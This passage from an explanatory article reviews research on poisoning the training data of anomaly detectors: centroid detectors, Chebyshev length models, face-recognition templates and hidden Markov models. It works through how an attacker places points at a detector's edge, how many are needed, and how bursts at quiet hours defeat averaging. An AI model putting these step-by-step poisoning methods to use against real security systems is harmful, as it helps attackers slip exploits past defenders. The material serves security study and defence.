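# How Training-Data Poisoning Affects Different Types of Anomaly Detector

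## How anomaly detectors learn what is normal, and how training data is poisoned

An anomaly detector is a model fitted to data that its operators take to be normal. It scores each new piece of data by how far it departs from that norm, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Security teams use these detectors on web servers, company networks and industrial plants, mainly to catch attacks that nobody has seen before. The older approach relies on signatures, which are patterns that match known attacks, so it always lags behind new ones. In 2003, the network monitor Snort had 1,931 signatures, 868 of them for web attacks (Kruegel and Vigna, *Anomaly Detection of Web-based Attacks*, 2003), but no public list can cover a flaw in a program that a company wrote for its own site.

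Anyone who can add to or alter a detector's training data can change what the detector accepts. Security researchers call this data poisoning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace the first cases to attacks in 2006 on software that generated signatures for computer worms and in 2008 on spam filters. How poisoning works depends on the type of detector, because each type reduces the training data to a different form, such as an average, a table of probabilities, a set of stored examples or the weights of a neural network.

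### A detector for web requests

Kruegel and Vigna's detector reads a web server's log. A typical entry records a request to run a program called access.pl with two parameters, a user name ("johndoe") and a credential ("admin"). The detector keeps a profile for every program and every parameter. Each profile combines several simple models of features such as the length of a value, the distribution of its characters and whether it comes from a short list of permitted words. User names, for example, are short and vary little in length, while an attack that overflows a program's memory buffer may need several hundred bytes.

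During training the length model computes the mean μ and the variance σ² of the lengths it meets. For a new value of length *l* it returns

p(*l*) = σ² / (*l* − μ)²

The formula comes from Chebyshev's inequality. Whatever the shape of the true distribution, the chance that a value lies further from the mean than the observed one is below p(*l*). The bound is loose, which suited Kruegel and Vigna because it flags only obvious outliers and so keeps false alarms down. The anomaly score is 1 − p, which the system multiplies by a weight and adds to the scores of the other models. To set the threshold, the system scores training requests with the finished profiles and adds 10% to the highest score.

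Suppose a detector uses only the length model, with a weight of 1. The user names in its training data average 8 characters with a variance of 4, and the longest has 14. The longest name gets p = 4/36 and a score of 0.889, so the threshold is 0.978. Any name of 22 characters or more then raises an alarm, including a 300-character buffer overflow attempt, which scores 0.99995.

### Why nobody checks the new data

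Normal behaviour changes over time. Network traffic varies with the time of day, and the system calls that a computer records (the requests its programs make to the operating system) depend on which programs are running. Kloft and Laskov (2012) give both examples in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* to explain why operators have to retrain their detectors regularly, in the extreme case after every new data point. The new data goes into training without verification.

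Training data is hard to clean by hand mainly because there is so much of it. In Kruegel and Vigna's tests, one hour of logs from a single Google web server held 490,704 requests that invoked a program, about 136 a second. In *Casting out Demons*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues worked with roughly 500 hours of network traffic and considered it futile to label or remove attacks by hand at that scale. They also assumed that most realistic training sets contain attacks, and that a detector trained on an attack will miss that attack and close variants of it. A larger training set represents normal traffic better, but it is also more likely to contain an attack.

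Operators could in principle supply fresh, cleaned data and recalibrate by hand, but this takes an expert's time at every site. Cretu's group set out to automate the job entirely in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*. Automation makes it more important to know what an attacker can add to the training data.

### How poison gets into the training set

Most attackers can only add data. In Kloft and Laskov's terms, borrowed from file permissions, they have "append" permission but no "write" permission. Anyone can send requests to a public web server, or submit malware samples to the web repositories and honeypots (decoy machines that collect attacks) from which defenders gather training examples. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* singles out submitting malware samples this way as the practical route. Altering stored data takes a deeper break-in,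 for instance into the historian, the server that logs a plant's sensor readings. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2018) call the two cases data injection and data modification. They distinguish both from tampering with the learning algorithm itself, which is much harder to defend against.

How often a detector trains also affects when an attacker can poison it. If it trains only once, the attacker must insert the poison before then, but a detector that keeps retraining gives the attacker a new chance each time. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) warned in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that a detector that keeps learning may be easier to mislead, and that defenders may find gradual poisoning hard to notice because the model is supposed to change.

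In Kloft and Laskov's model of continual retraining, the detector learns only from points it has accepted and discards the rest. The attacker usually has a target, an attack input that the detector should accept later, but can't make it familiar by sending it repeatedly, because the detector never learns from rejected points. The poison has to look normal itself and still shift the model in the attacker's favour. For example, points at the edge of the accepted region can drag an average towards the target a little at a time.

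In the earlier user-name example, a single request can be enough to disable the length model. Suppose the operator retrains the model on every request that raised no alarm, and an attacker sends one request with an 18-character name. It scores 0.960, under the threshold of 0.978, so it joins the training set. With a thousand names already there, it barely changes the mean or the variance, but it becomes the highest-scoring training request, at 0.959. The threshold is set 10% above the highest training score, so it rises to 1.055. Since no score can exceed 1, the length model will never raise an alarm again, however long the name. The attacker's request was harmless in itself, but it raised the threshold, which is the only number in the detector that depends on the most extreme training point. Kruegel and Vigna's full system adds up the scores of several models and does not retrain itself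 in this way, so one long name would hardly disable it.

One-off training may have no such filter, so attack records can go directly into the "normal" training data, whether an attacker inserted them or someone exported the data carelessly.

### Contamination and optimised poisoning

Researchers test detectors with two kinds of bad training data. Contamination is attack data that ends up in the normal training set without anyone having optimised it against the model. In optimised poisoning, the attacker computes the points that will do the most damage to a particular model, often by following the model's gradients, which show how a small change in a training point would change the result.

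Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) state in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* that they test contamination. Even their more selective strategy, which picks the attack records closest to the average of the clean data, does not use the detector under test to choose them. The comparison is fair because every detector receives the same bad data, but a detector that comes through unharmed has not been tested against data chosen specifically to harm it. An optimised attack comes nearer to the worst case, but its results apply mainly to the model for which the attacker computed it, and it generally assumes an attacker who knows a great deal.

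### Hidden attacks, false alarms and evasion

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) classifies attacks on learning systems in three ways, and much of the later literature uses its terms. An attack is "causative" if the attacker influences the training data and "exploratory" if the attacker only exploits the finished model. It is an "integrity" attack if the aim is to get hostile input through, and an "availability" attack if the aim is to make the system reject legitimate input. It is "targeted" if it concerns one particular input and "indiscriminate" if it concerns a broad class of them. Together these distinctions give eight classes of attack, and poisoning covers the four causative ones.

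In their example of poisoning that hides an attack, a spammer plans to send the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends innocent messages made of the same words, such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts words cannot distinguish the two, so after training on the innocent messages it lets the pitch through.

An unscrupulous merchant might also poison a security system's training data so that it blocks a competitor's sales traffic as an intrusion. Another attacker might want to cause so many false alarms that the administrator switches the detector off. Operators already have little time for extra alerts. On the Google logs, Kruegel and Vigna's detector produced almost five thousand alerts a day, which they thought one or two full-time employees could just about read. Most research on poisoned anomaly detectors,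 however, concerns poisoning meant to hide attacks.

Evasion is an exploratory attack. The attacker leaves the model alone and disguises the attack until its score falls below the threshold, for example by rewriting the unprintable bytes of an exploit as ordinary characters. Kloft and Laskov call this mimicry. They also describe the "red herring", junk sent to a working detector to set off false alarms, which also leaves the training data untouched. An evader has to disguise every attack without breaking it, whereas a successful poisoner can send the target attack unchanged. Backdoor poisoning has elements of both evasion and poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later puts the same pattern into the attack.

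### What the attacker knows and controls

The results of a poisoning experiment mean little without a description of the attacker. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) calls for this description to cover the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker may know the training data, the features (the model's input measurements), the learning algorithm, the fitted parameters and the system's responses to queries. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, while a black-box attacker knows almost nothing about it and can at most send queries and observe the answers. Gray-box attackers have partial knowledge. For example, the attacker in Ozbek and colleagues' study knows the features and the general design of the detector.

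Kloft and Laskov assume an attacker who knows the trained model exactly, and they give two reasons for this strong assumption. The first is that security engineers follow Kerckhoffs' principle, which holds that a protection must not depend on keeping its workings secret. The second is that an anomaly detector is unusually easy to copy, because an attacker who eavesdrops on the same application sees roughly the same normal data and can train a nearly identical model.

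Control of the data is harder for an attacker to get than knowledge. It is usually measured by ν, the attacker's share of incoming training data. Barreno and colleagues remark in the 2010 paper that it is hard to see how a detector could learn anything useful at ν = 1, so the interesting cases lie below that. The share an attacker could realistically control varies enormously between sites. Kruegel and Vigna's logs from a department at the University of California, Santa Barbara held 7,993 program requests over 297 days, about 27 a day. An attacker who sent another 27 a day would have a share of one half. In the Google log, the same 27 requests would be only a small share of those received in the first second.

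### Measuring the damage

Two figures recur in the experiments. The false-negative rate is the fraction of attacks that the detector misses. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of alarms that are real attacks) and recall (the fraction of attacks that raise an alarm), and it runs from 0 to 1. Take 1,000 records, 100 of them attacks:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | False-negative rate | Precision | F1 |
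|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | 80 | 20 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Poisoned to hide attacks | 40 | 60 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Poisoned to cause false alarms | 80 | 20 | 220 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

F1 falls in both poisoned cases, so it cannot show by itself which kind of damage occurred. The false-negative rate measures missed attacks but not false alarms. A detector that flagged all 1,000 records would have a perfect false-negative rate of 0 but an F1 of 0.18.

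Several of the later experiments use SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a dataset from a scaled-down, six-stage water plant in Singapore, with 51 sensors and actuators logged every second for 11 days. The plant ran normally for seven days and under attack for four. The dataset paper, *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017), reports 36 attacks, while *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, a web page by iTrust, the research centre behind the dataset, reports 41.

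### The main types of detector

- A centroid detector scores a point by its distance from the mean of the training data.
- A hidden Markov model treats a sequence of events as the output of unseen states that follow one another, and flags sequences to which it gives a low probability; simpler probability models count how often events or short runs of events occur.
- Principal component analysis finds the few directions in which normal data varies most, and scores a point by how much of it lies outside them.
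- Neighbour and density detectors compare a point with the training points closest to it.
- A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the training data and flags whatever falls outside.
- Neural detectors include the autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs normal data and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of trouble, and sequence models, which do something similar for readings over time.

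## Centroid detectors: moving the average toward an attack

A centroid detector reduces its training data to a single point, the mean, so how far a poisoner can move it can be calculated mathematically. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, trace the problem to the design of virus and intrusion detectors, and credit the first analysis to Nelson in 2005 and to a 2006 paper by Nelson and Joseph. That early work covered a detector that never discards training points. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, extended it to detectors that discard old data, and their longer 2012 paper added a defence based on false alarms.

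### Scoring and updating

A detector with training points x₁ to xₙ computes their mean

c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

and gives a new point x the score ‖x − c‖, the straight-line distance between the two. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold r, so the points it accepts fill a ball of radius r around c. A ball is a crude description of normal data. The same arithmetic still works, however, if a kernel function (a measure of similarity between two points) takes the place of ordinary distance, and the accepted region can then have a complicated shape in terms of the original measurements. The method is also cheap to run. Kloft and Laskov put its speed at over 3 gigabits of traffic per second on parallel hardware, and several well-known intrusion detection systems use it.

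In their model the detector retrains after every point it accepts, which moves the centre slightly toward that point. The radius never changes. Operators usually set it by hand after reviewing the alarms, and a rule for recalculating it would give the attacker a second thing to poison, as in the earlier example where one 18-character user name disabled the threshold.

The detector resists poisoning only because it rejects distant points. Without that filter, a single value can move a plain mean any distance if it is extreme enough (the mean's breakdown point is zero). With the filter, a poisoned point can move the centre by at most the radius divided by the number of training points.

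### The best place for a poisoned point

Call the target A and the starting centre c₀, and let a be a vector of length 1 that points from c₀ toward A. Kloft and Laskov measure the attacker's progress after i poisoned points by the relative displacement

D = (cᵢ − c₀) · a / r

The dot product measures how far the centre has moved toward the target, and dividing by r expresses that distance in radii. The detector accepts the target once the ball reaches it, so the attacker must move the centre by the distance from the ball's original edge to the target. A target 1.179 radii from the original centre therefore requires D = 0.179.

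A poisoned point must lie inside the current ball, or the detector discards it. We can therefore write the point as c + b, where b has length at most r. If the mean gives the point a weight of 1/m, the point raises D by (b · a)/(rm). This increase is largest when b points at the target and has length r. The poison is then at c + ra, on the edge of the ball in the target's direction, and raises D by 1/m.

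In a simple example, a detector has 1,000 training points, a centre at 0 and a radius of 10, and the attacker's target is at 11.79. The first poisoned point goes at 10 and moves the centre to 0.01. This moves the edge to 10.01, where the attacker can place the second poisoned point. After 179 points, the centre is at 1.79 and the edge has reached the target at 11.79. None of these points set off an alarm, and the attacker can now send the target.

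### Keeping all the data or only a window

The example assumes that a new point always has a weight of 1/1,000, as it does in a sliding window. If the detector keeps everything, the training set grows with each arrival and the k-th poisoned point has a weight of only 1/(n + k). The gains then add up to

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

where n is the number of clean points at the start. Solving for i shows that the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points, so the effort grows exponentially with the distance. Nelson and Joseph were the first to prove this, and they also showed that a limit on the number of retraining rounds does not remove the exponential growth.

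In a sliding window of size n the weight stays at 1/n. Every poisoned point then achieves as much as the one before, and

D = i/n

The attacker's effort now grows only in proportion to the distance. For n = 1,000 the two formulas give these numbers of poisoned points:

| Displacement needed (radii) | All data kept | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.058 | 60 | 58 |
| 0.179 | 196 | 179 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
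| 3 | about 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 | about 147,400 | 5,000 |

The top two rows are the nearest and the farthest of the 20 real exploits that Kloft and Laskov later measured. At those distances the logarithm is almost linear, and a detector that keeps all its data forces the attacker to add at most a tenth more poisoned points. The exponential guarantee helps much only against targets at least a radius beyond the edge, and all of their exploits were much closer than that.

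A detector that keeps every point adapts more and more slowly. After a million points, a new one has a weight of one millionth, so the detector hardly follows legitimate changes in the data, which are the reason for retraining it. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large sliding window as a compromise. Doubling the window size n doubles the number of poisoned points the attacker needs but halves the speed at which the detector adapts.

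Retraining in batches makes little difference when the attacker needs to move the centre only a short distance. If the operator retrains once a night, the attacker can send 179 copies of the same edge point during the day, and the nightly update moves the centre of a 1,000-point window by the same 0.179 radii. A single batch can never move the centre by more than one radius, because every point in it has to pass the old filter, but a target 0.179 radii away is well within that limit.

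### Which old point to discard

A detector with a sliding window needs a rule for choosing which old point to remove when a new one arrives. The formula D = i/n applies to the simplest rule, in which the detector subtracts the current mean instead of a stored point, so it only has to store the mean. Removing a random point gives the same result on average.

Discarding the oldest point, perhaps the most natural choice, is slightly worse for the defender. Kloft and Laskov remark only that the analysis is similar, but the result can be derived from the recursion. At first the oldest points are all clean, so each update removes a point that kept the centre near its original position. Until the clean points run out, the average displacement after i poisoned points in a window of n is (1 + 1/n)^i − 1. With a window of 1,000, about 165 poisoned points are enough to reach D = 0.179, and replacing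 the whole window moves the centre by 1.72 radii instead of 1.

A more promising rule discards the stored point nearest to the new one. The centre then moves by only 1/n of the distance between the two points, and the points in the window stay varied. An attacker who adds many points in one place would mostly replace earlier poison.

The rule works in low dimensions, where a ball full of training points has no large gaps. Kloft and Laskov use a rough volume argument to explain why it fails in high dimensions. Suppose n training points divide a ball of radius R into n equal cells, each roughly a small ball of radius ρ. In d dimensions, volume grows as the d-th power of the radius, so ρ is about R/n^(1/d). For 100 points in two dimensions, ρ is a tenth of R, so a poisoned point that replaces its nearest neighbour moves the centre only slightly. In 100 dimensions, ρ is about 95% of R. Even the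 nearest neighbour is almost a full radius away, and replacing it moves the centre nearly as far as replacing the mean would.

To test this, they sampled 100 training points from a bell-shaped distribution in 2 to 100 dimensions, set the radius to give a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and inserted 500 poisoned points, each placed to move the center as far as possible at that step. In every case, the displacement grew linearly with the number of poisoned points. In two dimensions, the attack was about as slow as against a detector that keeps all its data. In the highest dimensions, it was faster than against the simple mean-discarding rule, so the more elaborate rule made the detector less secure there.

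Web traffic is high-dimensional, which favours the attacker. Kloft and Laskov described each request by its runs of three consecutive bytes, which gives 256³, or about 16.8 million, possible dimensions. Most of these carry no information, but capturing 99% of the variation among 1,000 requests still took 250 directions. They conclude that an attacker could move the centre almost as fast under the nearest-neighbour rule as under the mean-discarding rule.

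### A ceiling when the attacker controls only part of the data

So far every new point has come from the attacker. On a working server, normal requests keep arriving as well, and they pull the centre back. Suppose that each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν and from normal traffic otherwise, and that the detector uses the mean-discarding rule. A poisoned point raises D by 1/n, as before. Normal points lie on average at the original centre, so a normal point lowers D by D/n on average. The expected change per arrival is

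ν/n − (1 − ν)D/n

The pull of normal data grows as the centre moves away from it. Progress therefore slows down, and it stops when the two terms are equal, at

D = ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker who controls 5% of the data cannot move the centre by more than 0.053 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. The limit is 0.25 radii with 20% of the data and one radius with half. This guarantee is much stronger than the exponential bound, under which an attacker with enough points can still reach a distant target.

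An attack fails if the displacement it needs is greater than ν/(1 − ν). (The 2012 paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.) Turned around, the formula gives the critical share for a target at distance D beyond the edge:

ν = D/(1 + D)

The quantity ν/(1 − ν) is also the number of poisoned points per normal point. To reach a target 0.179 radii beyond the edge, an attacker therefore has to send about one poisoned request for every 5.6 normal ones, or 15.2% of all requests.

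The ceiling describes the average displacement. Actual displacements scatter around it, less widely as the window grows. In a simulation with ν = 0.05 and a window of 100,000 points, Kloft and Laskov found that the centre followed the predicted curve closely over 500,000 arrivals.

Plain contamination requires the same share of poison as the online attack. Suppose a centroid detector is trained once, without a filter, and a fraction ν of the training set consists of copies of the target. The mean then lies a fraction ν of the way from the clean centre to the target, and the target's distance from the mean falls from 1 + D radii to (1 − ν)(1 + D). If the radius stays the same, the detector accepts the target once this distance reaches 1, which again happens at ν = D/(1 + D). The two cases agree because an online attack that only just succeeds ends by placing poison at the target itself. Without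 a filter, though, an optimised attack could move the mean just as far with a single very distant point.

### Stopping updates when false alarms rise

The derivation of the ceiling depends on normal points continuing to enter the training set. As the ball moves toward the target, some normal points on the far side fall outside it. The detector rejects them, so they no longer pull the centre back and the attack speeds up.

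Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to watch the false-alarm rate, the fraction of normal points that the detector rejects. If it exceeds a cap α, the operator stops the updates or restores an earlier, safe version of the model. The cap limits the damage in two ways. At least a fraction 1 − α of the normal points still pull the centre back, and the loss of the others can tilt the average of the accepted ones toward the target by only a small amount, at most α radii. Balancing the forces again gives

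D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With α = 0, the bound equals the earlier one. With α = 0.005 and a share of 15%, it rises from 0.176 to 0.182 radii.

α must be high enough that harmless fluctuations don't keep switching the updates off, but low enough that someone can intervene before an attack finishes. Kloft and Laskov mixed poisoned points into normal web requests at various shares and recorded the highest false-alarm rate over 10,000 updates and ten runs. They set α at 0.5%, compared with a starting false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. They measured the rate on 500 held-back requests, where 0.5% is two or three requests, so a healthy detector and one under attack differed very little in absolute terms. For practical use, they propose storing incoming data for a period such as 24 hours, estimating the false-alarm rate on the whole batch, and only then letting the detector train on it.

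The cap makes the ceiling reliable, but it does not stop an attacker whose share is above the critical value. Someone must also know which alarms are false, because if the operator counted all alarms, an attacker could stop the detector from learning by sending junk requests. A legitimate change in traffic also pushes normal points outside the ball, so the cap may switch off learning just when the detector most needs updating.

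### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on requests recorded over ten days at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST in Germany. The recording held 145,069 requests, averaging 489 bytes, and they drew 2,950 of these at random. For attacks, they used 69 samples of 20 real exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing computer security, and adjusted them to look like ordinary requests to the same server. Without poisoning, the detector scored 0.987 on a measure of detection at false-alarm rates below 1%, where a perfect detector scores 1.

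Kloft and Laskov began with an attacker who controls all new data. The detector had 250 training requests and discarded the nearest neighbour of each new point, which is the hardest rule to attack. All 20 exploits eventually got through, after the attacker had overwritten between 5 and about 88 of the original requests (2% to 35%). Progress was linear, as the theory predicts, but only about half as fast as the formula for the mean-discarding rule predicts. They attribute the difference to the approximations needed to turn ideal poisoned points into real requests.

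For an attacker with a limited share, they measured how far each exploit lay beyond the edge of a ball fitted to 1,000 normal requests, and calculated the critical share from the distance. These are the five nearest exploits and the farthest one:

| Exploit | Distance beyond the edge (radii) | Critical share of training data |
|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin overflow | 0.058 | 5.5% |
| AWStats ConfigDir | 0.067 | 6.3% |
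| Barracuda Image | 0.073 | 6.8% |
| PHP Include | 0.097 | 8.8% |
| Pajax | 0.107 | 9.7% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 | 15.2% |

The other 14 lay between 0.153 and 0.178 radii beyond the edge, with critical shares between 13.2% and 15.1%. All the attacks were close to the boundary, partly because the detector scales every request to the same length. This scaling keeps long requests from counting as anomalous merely for being long, but it also limits how far any request can be from the centre.

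The critical shares come from the simple ceiling, which omits the allowance for rejected normal points. Including the allowance, with a cap of 0.5%, lowers the largest share at which the detector is provably safe from 15.2% to 14.8% for the farthest exploit and from 5.5% to 5.0% for the nearest. The allowance matters more for near targets because it adds about the same small distance in every case.

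Simulated attacks agreed well with the predictions. For the WebDAV exploit, which needs a displacement of about 0.18, Kloft and Laskov tried shares of 5%, 10%, 14% and 16%. The attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%, on either side of the predicted 15.2%. Even the successful attack was slow. At 16% the ceiling is 0.190 radii, only just beyond the target, and by the formula the centre needs about three and a half window lengths of traffic to get there. More than half a window's worth of that traffic has to be poison, three times what an attacker with full control would need. For the ALT-N exploit, with a predicted critical share of 5.5%, the attack succeeded at 6% and failed at 4.5%. (The text of the paper gives the last figure as 0.45, but the plot shows 0.045.)

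Kloft and Laskov think that reaching these shares could take exorbitant effort on highly visible sites. The Fraunhofer server, however, received only about 14,500 requests a day, so an attacker would need to send roughly 2,600 poisoned requests a day for the farthest exploit and about 840 for the nearest. One computer could easily send either number. For the farthest exploit, the attacker would have to send 24 poisoned requests a second to the Google server in Kruegel and Vigna's study, but only five a day to the university department's server.

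### What the ceiling assumes

The proofs assume that the detector's initial centre is calculated only from harmless data. If the initial training set already contains attacks, the centre starts closer to the attacker's target. Automatically sanitising the training data can help, although Kloft and Laskov expect that an attacker who knows the filtering models could get poisoned data past them too.

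They also assume that the average of the normal data stays where it was at the start. This assumption fits poorly with online learning, which is meant to adapt to changing data. If traffic drifts, normal points pull the centre toward their new average, and the ceiling applies around that point instead. The drift can help or hinder the attacker, depending on whether it moves the centre toward the target or away from it.

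The version with the false-alarm cap also requires normal data to be spread symmetrically around the centre along the line toward the target. Otherwise, restoring the safe model could itself push the centre toward the target. Bell-shaped data meets this condition, but data transformed by a kernel may not. Kloft and Laskov report that the bounds were still accurate in their experiments. With kernels, the theory also assumes the attacker can use poisoned points that may not correspond to any possible request. This overstates the danger, which is safer in a security analysis than understating it.

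Perhaps the model's most fragile assumption is that the attacker's share stays constant from one point to the next. An attacker who averages 5% over a day could send everything during a quiet hour at night and control most of the data for that hour. If the window holds only an hour of traffic, the share during that hour is what matters, and the ceiling for 5% gives no protection. A window that covers at least a full day removes most of this advantage, because a burst then has to be large compared with the whole day's traffic.

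### Poisoned face templates

In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) applied the idea to face recognition. A phone that recognises its owner stores a template, a small set of measurements of the owner's face, and may add new measurements after each successful login. The attacker wants the phone to also accept a second face. One of the three classifiers they tested was a centroid detector that keeps all its data, which should be the hardest case to poison.

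Their attackers knew much less than Kloft and Laskov's. They knew the neural network that turns a picture into measurements, but not the stored template, and had only one picture of the owner. They also had to present everything to a real camera. Across 1,000 attacker-victim pairs, the attack still worked in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten attempts to insert poison. When the attackers did not know the network either, about 15% of attacks succeeded.

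Keeping all the data helps little here because the logarithmic bound depends on i/n, and a face template has a very small n. With ten stored samples, ten poisoned ones can move the centre by up to ln 2, or 0.69 radii. For a web server with 1,000 training requests, it would take about a thousand poisoned requests to move the centre as far.

Lovisotto and colleagues also found that the system's error rates hardly changed after a successful attack. The owner could still log in and strangers other than the attacker still could not, so a false-alarm cap would have been of little use. They proposed a defence that detects when the centre keeps moving in one direction. Poisoned points all push it the same way, whereas ordinary variation in a person's appearance moves it in varying directions. The defence caught over 99% of attacks after two poisoned samples. But legitimate changes, such as a new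 beard or different lighting, can also push the centre one way for a while. When the defence was set so that missed attacks and false alarms were equally common, both rates were 7% to 14%.

### Filters that do not move

In Kloft and Laskov's model, the accepted region moves with the centre, so each successful step lets the attacker place the next point further out. A defender can prevent this by keeping the filter fixed. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) examines such a filter for classifiers that learn from a stream of labelled data. The filter calculates the centre of each class from clean starting data that the attacker cannot alter, and discards any later point too far from its class's centre. Even an attacker who knows exactly how the filter works cannot shift it.

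A fixed filter lowers the limit on how far an attacker can move a centroid detector's centre. Each poisoned point must lie within one radius of the original centre, so once the centre has moved by D radii, another point can move it at most (1 − D)/n radii further. The normal data pull the centre back, and the two effects balance at D = ν, compared with ν/(1 − ν) without the fixed filter. Even an attacker who supplies nearly all the data therefore cannot move the centre by more than one radius.

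The gain would be small against the exploits in the web tests. The critical share would rise from 15.2% to 17.9% for the WebDAV exploit and from 5.5% to 5.8% for the ALT-N exploit. A fixed filter is much more useful against distant targets, but if normal traffic moves out of the original ball, the detector will reject that traffic until someone supplies new clean data.

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) analyse a running mean under a similar restriction in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*. Their update rule takes a weighted average of the old estimate and the latest point, and is the same as the mean-discarding rule with a weight of 1/n. Each new point comes from the attacker with a fixed probability. The attacker sees the model's whole history and may choose any point within a set distance of the true mean. For normally distributed data, Bose and colleagues prove upper limits on the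 average squared error that any such attacker can cause in the long run.

Bose and colleagues also tested a defence that adds random noise to every update, and they tuned the shape of the noise on ten sample distributions. On 50 new distributions in 20 dimensions, the defended mean had a much lower error under attack than the undefended one. However, their attacker gains from an error in any direction, while an attacker with a target needs to move the centre in one particular direction. They did not test the noise on an anomaly detector.

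The calculations in this section all concern a single centre. *Online Data Poisoning Attack* (2019) considers a clustering model with several centres, where each new point moves every centre by an amount that depends on the distance between them. Because one poisoned point shifts all the centres that describe normal data, a single displacement D can't measure the attacker's progress.

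## Hidden Markov models: how inserted sequences change the learned probabilities

Many attacks consist of ordinary events in an unusual order. For example, a hijacked program may make its usual system calls in an order that its own code would never produce. A hidden Markov model (HMM) assigns a probability to the order of events. In *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls*, Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter (1999) trained HMMs on traces, which list every system call a process makes from start to finish. Most of their programs used about 40 different calls, so they gave most of the models 40 states, and each of these models required estimating about 3,200 probabilities. Training on the largest dataset took about two months, while simpler methods took a few hours.

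### States, transitions and symbols

An HMM assumes that a system is always in one of a fixed number of states that nobody can observe. At each step it emits a visible symbol, such as a system call, and then either stays in the same state or moves to another. Three sets of probabilities describe the model:

- the initial probability πᵢ that a sequence begins in state i
- the transition probability aᵢⱼ that the system moves from state i to state j
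- the emission probability bᵢ(k) that state i produces symbol k

A toy model of a printing program might have two states, "copying" and "finishing". It always starts by copying, and its other probabilities are:

| Current state | Next: copying | Next: finishing | Emits read | Emits write | Emits close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Finishing | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

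Many different paths through the states could have produced a given sequence. The forward recursion adds up their probabilities without listing the paths one by one. It keeps a running value αₜ(j), the probability of seeing the first t symbols and ending in state j:

α₁(j) = πⱼ bⱼ(x₁)

αₜ(j) = bⱼ(xₜ) × Σᵢ αₜ₋₁(i) aᵢⱼ

For the sequence read, write, close, the values after the first symbol are 0.5 for copying and 0 for finishing. After the second, they are 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.18 and 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005. After the third, they are 0.0163 and 0.0176, so the whole sequence has a probability of 0.0163 + 0.0176 = 0.0339. The same three calls in reverse order have a probability of 0.0167.

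Longer sequences are always less probable, so detectors usually divide the natural logarithm of the probability by the number of symbols. The two orders then score −1.13 and −1.36 per symbol. A detector raises an alarm when the score falls below its threshold.

Detectors can also use other scoring rules. *HMMPayl* (Ariu and Giacinto, 2010) cut each web request into short overlapping runs of bytes and averaged the probabilities of the runs. Warrender's group checked every system call separately and flagged any call that the model could produce only through a transition or emission below a set probability.

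### Training by expected counts

If the states were visible, training would be a matter of counting. The probability of moving from copying to finishing would be the number of such moves divided by the number of departures from copying. Because the states are hidden, the standard training method, the Baum-Welch algorithm, uses expected counts instead:

1. Start with a guess at all the probabilities, usually a random one.
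2. For every step of every training sequence, use the current probabilities to calculate how likely the system was to be in each state and to make each transition. This takes the forward recursion and a similar one that runs backward from the end.
3. Add up these likelihoods over all the training sequences.
4. Replace each probability with a ratio of the totals, and go back to step 2 until the fit stops improving.

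The new transition and emission probabilities are

aᵢⱼ = (expected moves from i to j) / (expected departures from i)

bᵢ(k) = (expected times that i emitted k) / (expected visits to i)

Expected counts can be fractions. At the end of the sequence "read, write, close", the toy model is in the finishing state with probability 0.0176/0.0339, or 0.52. The close call therefore adds 0.52 to the count for finishing and 0.48 to the count for copying.

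### What an inserted sequence does to the counts

The totals in step 3 are sums over sequences, so an inserted sequence simply adds to them. Let Cᵢⱼ and Cᵢ be the expected moves and departures in the clean data, and Pᵢⱼ and Pᵢ those in the poison. The re-estimated probability is

aᵢⱼ = (Cᵢⱼ + Pᵢⱼ) / (Cᵢ + Pᵢ)

This is a weighted average of the clean estimate and the estimate from the poison alone, in which the poison has the weight

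wᵢ = Pᵢ / (Cᵢ + Pᵢ)

Training estimates each state's transition probabilities only from departures from that state, so an attacker who supplies a tiny part of all the data can still supply most of the departures from a state that normal data seldom visits. The same applies to emission probabilities.

Detectors that keep updating their frequencies face this problem continually. Emerald, an intrusion detector, compared recent event frequencies with a long-term record and gave more weight to newer data. Warrender and colleagues warned in 1999 that an intruder could train such a system to shift its definition of normal toward the intrusion. Giving old data less weight shrinks Cᵢ, and a steady supply of poisoned data eventually brings wᵢ to the attacker's share of the current departures from state i.

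### Ten copies of a new transition

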